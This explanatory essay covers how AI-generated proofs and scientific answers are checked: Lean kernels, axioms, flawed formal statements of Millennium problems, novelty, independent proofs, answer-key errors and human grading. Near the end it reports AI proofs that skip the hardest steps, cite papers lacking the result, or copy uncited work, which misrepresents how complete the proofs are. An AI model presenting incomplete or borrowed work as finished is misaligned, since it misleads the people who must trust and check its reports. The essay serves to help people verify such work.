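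`theorem small (p q : Prop) (h : p → q) (hp : p) : q := h hp`

Here p and q are any two statements, h is a proof that p implies q, and hp is a proof of p. h works like a function that turns a proof of p into a proof of q, so applying it to hp gives the proof of q that the theorem requires. If the last part were just "hp", Lean would reject the theorem, because hp proves p instead of q.

People and AI models usually write longer proofs as a series of commands, such as "simplify this expression". A large program called the elaborator expands the commands into a complete proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) opened, Niels Voss explains that the elaborator has bugs and may let a wrong proof through, but the kernel should catch it. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the author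 or the elaborator. Ramos and colleagues had AI help with their proof, but this is no reason to doubt it, because the proof checker Isabelle verified the final version.

Kernels can have bugs too. The researcher Mario Carneiro found one, since fixed, in Lean's kernel in May 2025. Checking a result in a second system helps because Lean and Isabelle are unlikely to have the same bug. The Jacobian counterexample has passed checks in both.

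A reader is easier to fool than Lean's kernel. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and fill it in later. Voss describes how some proofs in a paper on the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 turned out to be false. A bug in an old version of Lean inserted "sorry" without any warning when a certain search command failed.

The command `#print axioms` would have exposed this, because it lists everything that a proof takes for granted. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements of seven famous problems, allows only Lean's three standard axioms:

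- propext: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- Classical.choice: if a collection is not empty, a proof may pick a member of it.
- Quot.sound: if a proof groups related objects together, two related objects count as the same.

An author may have a good reason to add another axiom, such as needing an earlier theorem that nobody has yet formalized in Lean. But if that theorem is false, the new proof does not establish its conclusion. Rute says that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

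The list of axioms can also be falsified. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used Lean's own programming tools to produce a "proof" of a contradiction that the command didn't flag. Newer tools such as Comparator give better protection. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and the tool checks whether the submitted proof proves it. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository for its fluid proofs, includes instructions for checking them with Comparator.

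### Whether the formal statement matches the headline

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to check whether this statement means what mathematicians intended.

An incident in January 2026 shows how badly a formal statement can go wrong. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop infinite speeds. The collection of Millennium problems had a Lean version, which members of a forum examined in a thread that Freeman (2026) started, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*. They found two serious mistakes:

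- A solution that stays smooth forever had to last for an infinite time, but the file stored the time as an ordinary number. No ordinary number is infinite, so a few lines of Lean proved that no such solution exists.
- A solution had to obey the equations only within a certain region, and the file allowed that region to be empty. Anyone could then extend any solution by another second, which proved that no solution ever breaks down.

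Mirek Olšák combined the two into a joke "solution" to the problem. Lean accepted it, though it contained no fluid dynamics.

Later reviews of the collection found more faults. In its version of P versus NP, every yes-or-no problem of the relevant kind counted as being in NP. Its version of the Hodge conjecture was trivially true because the geometric objects it described had no points. The collection now includes small test theorems that expose such faults, and marks two of its seven statements as unfit for use.

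People noticed these mistakes because the problems are famous. Jason Rute worries more about minor theorems, which few people will examine. Timothy Chow adds that an ordinary referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem is the same as the one in a paper.

The formal statement also matters for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles the problem. Statements A and B say smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. Statements C and D say solutions can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D.

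The paper's abstract doesn't mention the force. It describes a fluid that starts at rest and reaches unlimited speed. An expert could infer that something must push the fluid, since it would otherwise stay at rest, but other readers could easily conclude that it speeds up by itself.

The theorem would be trivial without the word "smooth". Suppose an object starts at rest and its speed increases at a rate equal to the force on it. With a force of 1/(1 − t)², the speed is 1/(1 − t) − 1, which becomes infinite at t = 1, but only because the force does too. If the force never exceeds 10, the speed can't exceed 10 by t = 1. In OpenAI's solution, the force stays smooth while the speed grows without limit, so the breakdown must come from the fluid's own motion.

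The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company doubted whether the result met the formal criteria. The decision is weak evidence of such doubt, because the official problem explicitly lists statements C and D, which allow an external force, as answers. But a proof with a force doesn't establish breakdown without one. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of that separate theorem on 20 November, as Tao describes in a later post on the unforced results.

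### Whether the result is new

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in existing papers, and Weil deleted the post. The answers were still useful to Bloom, but they were evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature well, not that it could solve open problems.

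In May 2026, OpenAI announced its next major result of this kind, a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that this time the company released the result together with comments from experts. Bloom was among the mathematicians who wrote about the proof.

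Checking novelty requires people who know the field, because an earlier solution may use different terms or appear as a step in a proof of something else. AI models can help with the search. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematicians collected unpublished problems to test AI systems. They had to discard two, one because a model reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper that quickly led to the answer. If a search finds nothing, a checker can say only that no earlier proof is known.

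A new theorem can also rest mainly on existing ideas. In the same exercise, several AI solutions to one problem borrowed from the problem author's earlier paper, sometimes line by line, without citing it. Quanta Magazine reports that the fluid results of both OpenAI and Buckmaster's team relied heavily on methods that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. A novelty check should therefore establish who contributed the ideas as well as who first proved the theorem.

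### Several proofs of one theorem

Mathematicians also gain confidence in a theorem when different people prove it in different ways. After AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, others soon proved the refutation in different ways.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The solver has to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, better algorithms could reduce the exponent from n to a fraction of n, such as a tenth, but not below some fixed fraction.

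OpenAI's algorithm has no such limit. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, gives its running time on his blog as roughly exp(n/√log n). Because √log n grows without bound, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. But √log n grows extremely slowly. If the formula held exactly, with natural logarithms, the exponent would fall to a tenth of n only when n was about 10⁴³.

No computer could test the algorithm at that size. Running it on small puzzles could reveal a wrong answer, but couldn't show how the running time grows. Unlike the Jacobian counterexample, the result therefore depends on a proof.

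Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's result came with a Lean-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the main algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its proof.

If that date is right, Anthropic's model can't have copied the published proof, so it derived the result independently. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic about the date, though a hash commitment made on 16 October would have let them check it. The simpler proofs are less independent as discoveries because their authors already knew the hypothesis was false and could study how OpenAI had refuted it. But each is a complete argument that readers can judge without OpenAI's proof.

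Once Lean has checked a proof, another proof adds little assurance that the formal argument is valid. It is more useful for checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If the formal statement had contained a loophole, like the one for Navier–Stokes in January, other people would probably have failed to prove the theorem as ordinarily stated. A shorter proof also lets more people understand why the theorem is true.

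Two results can be described the same way without confirming each other. In September, OpenAI and Buckmaster's team both announced that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. Buckmaster's version included an outside force and OpenAI's did not, so neither proof confirmed the other.

### The committee on quantum Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The formal statement of this result is unusually hard to judge. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the prize problem, explains the problem in prose, starting from the physics of particles and fields, so somebody has to translate that prose into exact definitions.

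The public collection of Millennium problems shows how difficult it is to formalize a problem faithfully. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* warns that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy its statement that a Yang–Mills theory exists, because its definitions didn't properly connect the theory to Yang–Mills or to relativity. Lean's kernel would accept a proof about the toy model, since the proof would be valid for the statement as written.

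A committee of five outside experts examined OpenAI's proof and accepted it in November. Unlike Lean, such a committee can judge whether the definitions describe the theory that physicists mean and whether the theorem answers the question that Jaffe and Witten asked. Its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work behind the proof.

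A proof assistant's kernel would reject a wrong step that experts may miss when they read a very long proof. It would still accept a bad definition, which the experts may notice.

The proof covers only half of the prize problem. The other half is to prove a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Yam News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported in late November that this half was still unsolved.

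### When the answer key is wrong

No proof checker exists for most scientific answers, so evaluators compare them with an expert's answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan et al. (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. They asked for numerical answers that are hard to guess, to avoid relying on a model as the judge.

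The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 problems correctly when it could search the web. The researchers initially marked several of those answers wrong. When they looked again and consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found a subtle error in the expert's solution to each one, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 6% of the key's answers are wrong and a model's mistakes are unrelated to them. If the model gets 60% of the questions right, it will be right in only about 8% of its disagreements with the key. If it gets 98% right, it will be right in about 75% of them. Evaluators can reasonably trust the key over a weak model, but they should suspect the key first when a strong model disagrees with it.

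Checking only the answers marked wrong biases the score upwards, because corrections can then only raise it. It also misses mistakes that the model and the expert share. Many of the problems adapt calculations from published papers, and the models' results without web access suggest that they have memorised much of that literature. An error in a paper could therefore appear in both the answer key and the model's answer, and nobody would check it because the answer would be marked correct.

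Evaluators can make a key more reliable in several ways:

- A second expert solves each problem before the test, without seeing the first solution.
- When a model and the key disagree, a reviewer compares the two solutions without knowing which is which.
- Reviewers also examine a random sample of the answers that agree with the key.
- After every correction, the evaluators grade all the models again and publish both versions of the key.

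Sometimes the question itself is unclear. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, so they accepted the agents' different choices. An evaluator with a stricter key could report lower scores for the same answers.

A checker can sometimes verify an answer without an answer key. The one problem that no agent solved shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. A checker can solve any proposed equation and compare its curve with the original, so a model's equation may differ from the expert's and still be acceptable.

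### Proofs that people have to grade

Many mathematical proofs also come without a Lean version. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions whose answers had never appeared online. They posted encrypted answers at the same time and released the readable versions about a week later, on 13 February 2026. In the meantime, the public could try the questions with any AI system.

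The encryption served the same purposes as a hash commitment. The secrecy wasn't perfect, though, because the mathematicians had tested many of the questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. They had opted out of sharing their data for training, but the companies still kept the data for days or weeks.

The first round had no formal grading, and the organisers didn't verify how much people had helped the AI systems. In the second round, in June, they ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. An expert first checked each human solution, and some needed revision. About 30 specialists then graded the 39 AI solutions without knowing which system had written each one. At least two specialists graded each solution.

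For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. This figure counts the best result from four systems, so it overstates what a user of any one of them could expect. One solution used a new approach that impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

The referees often found that the AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones. Some stated that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. A reader who checked only the detailed parts would get a false impression of the whole proof. Lean would reject a proof with such a gap, because each step needs a complete justification. Without a formal version, a referee should start with the step that the proof explains least.
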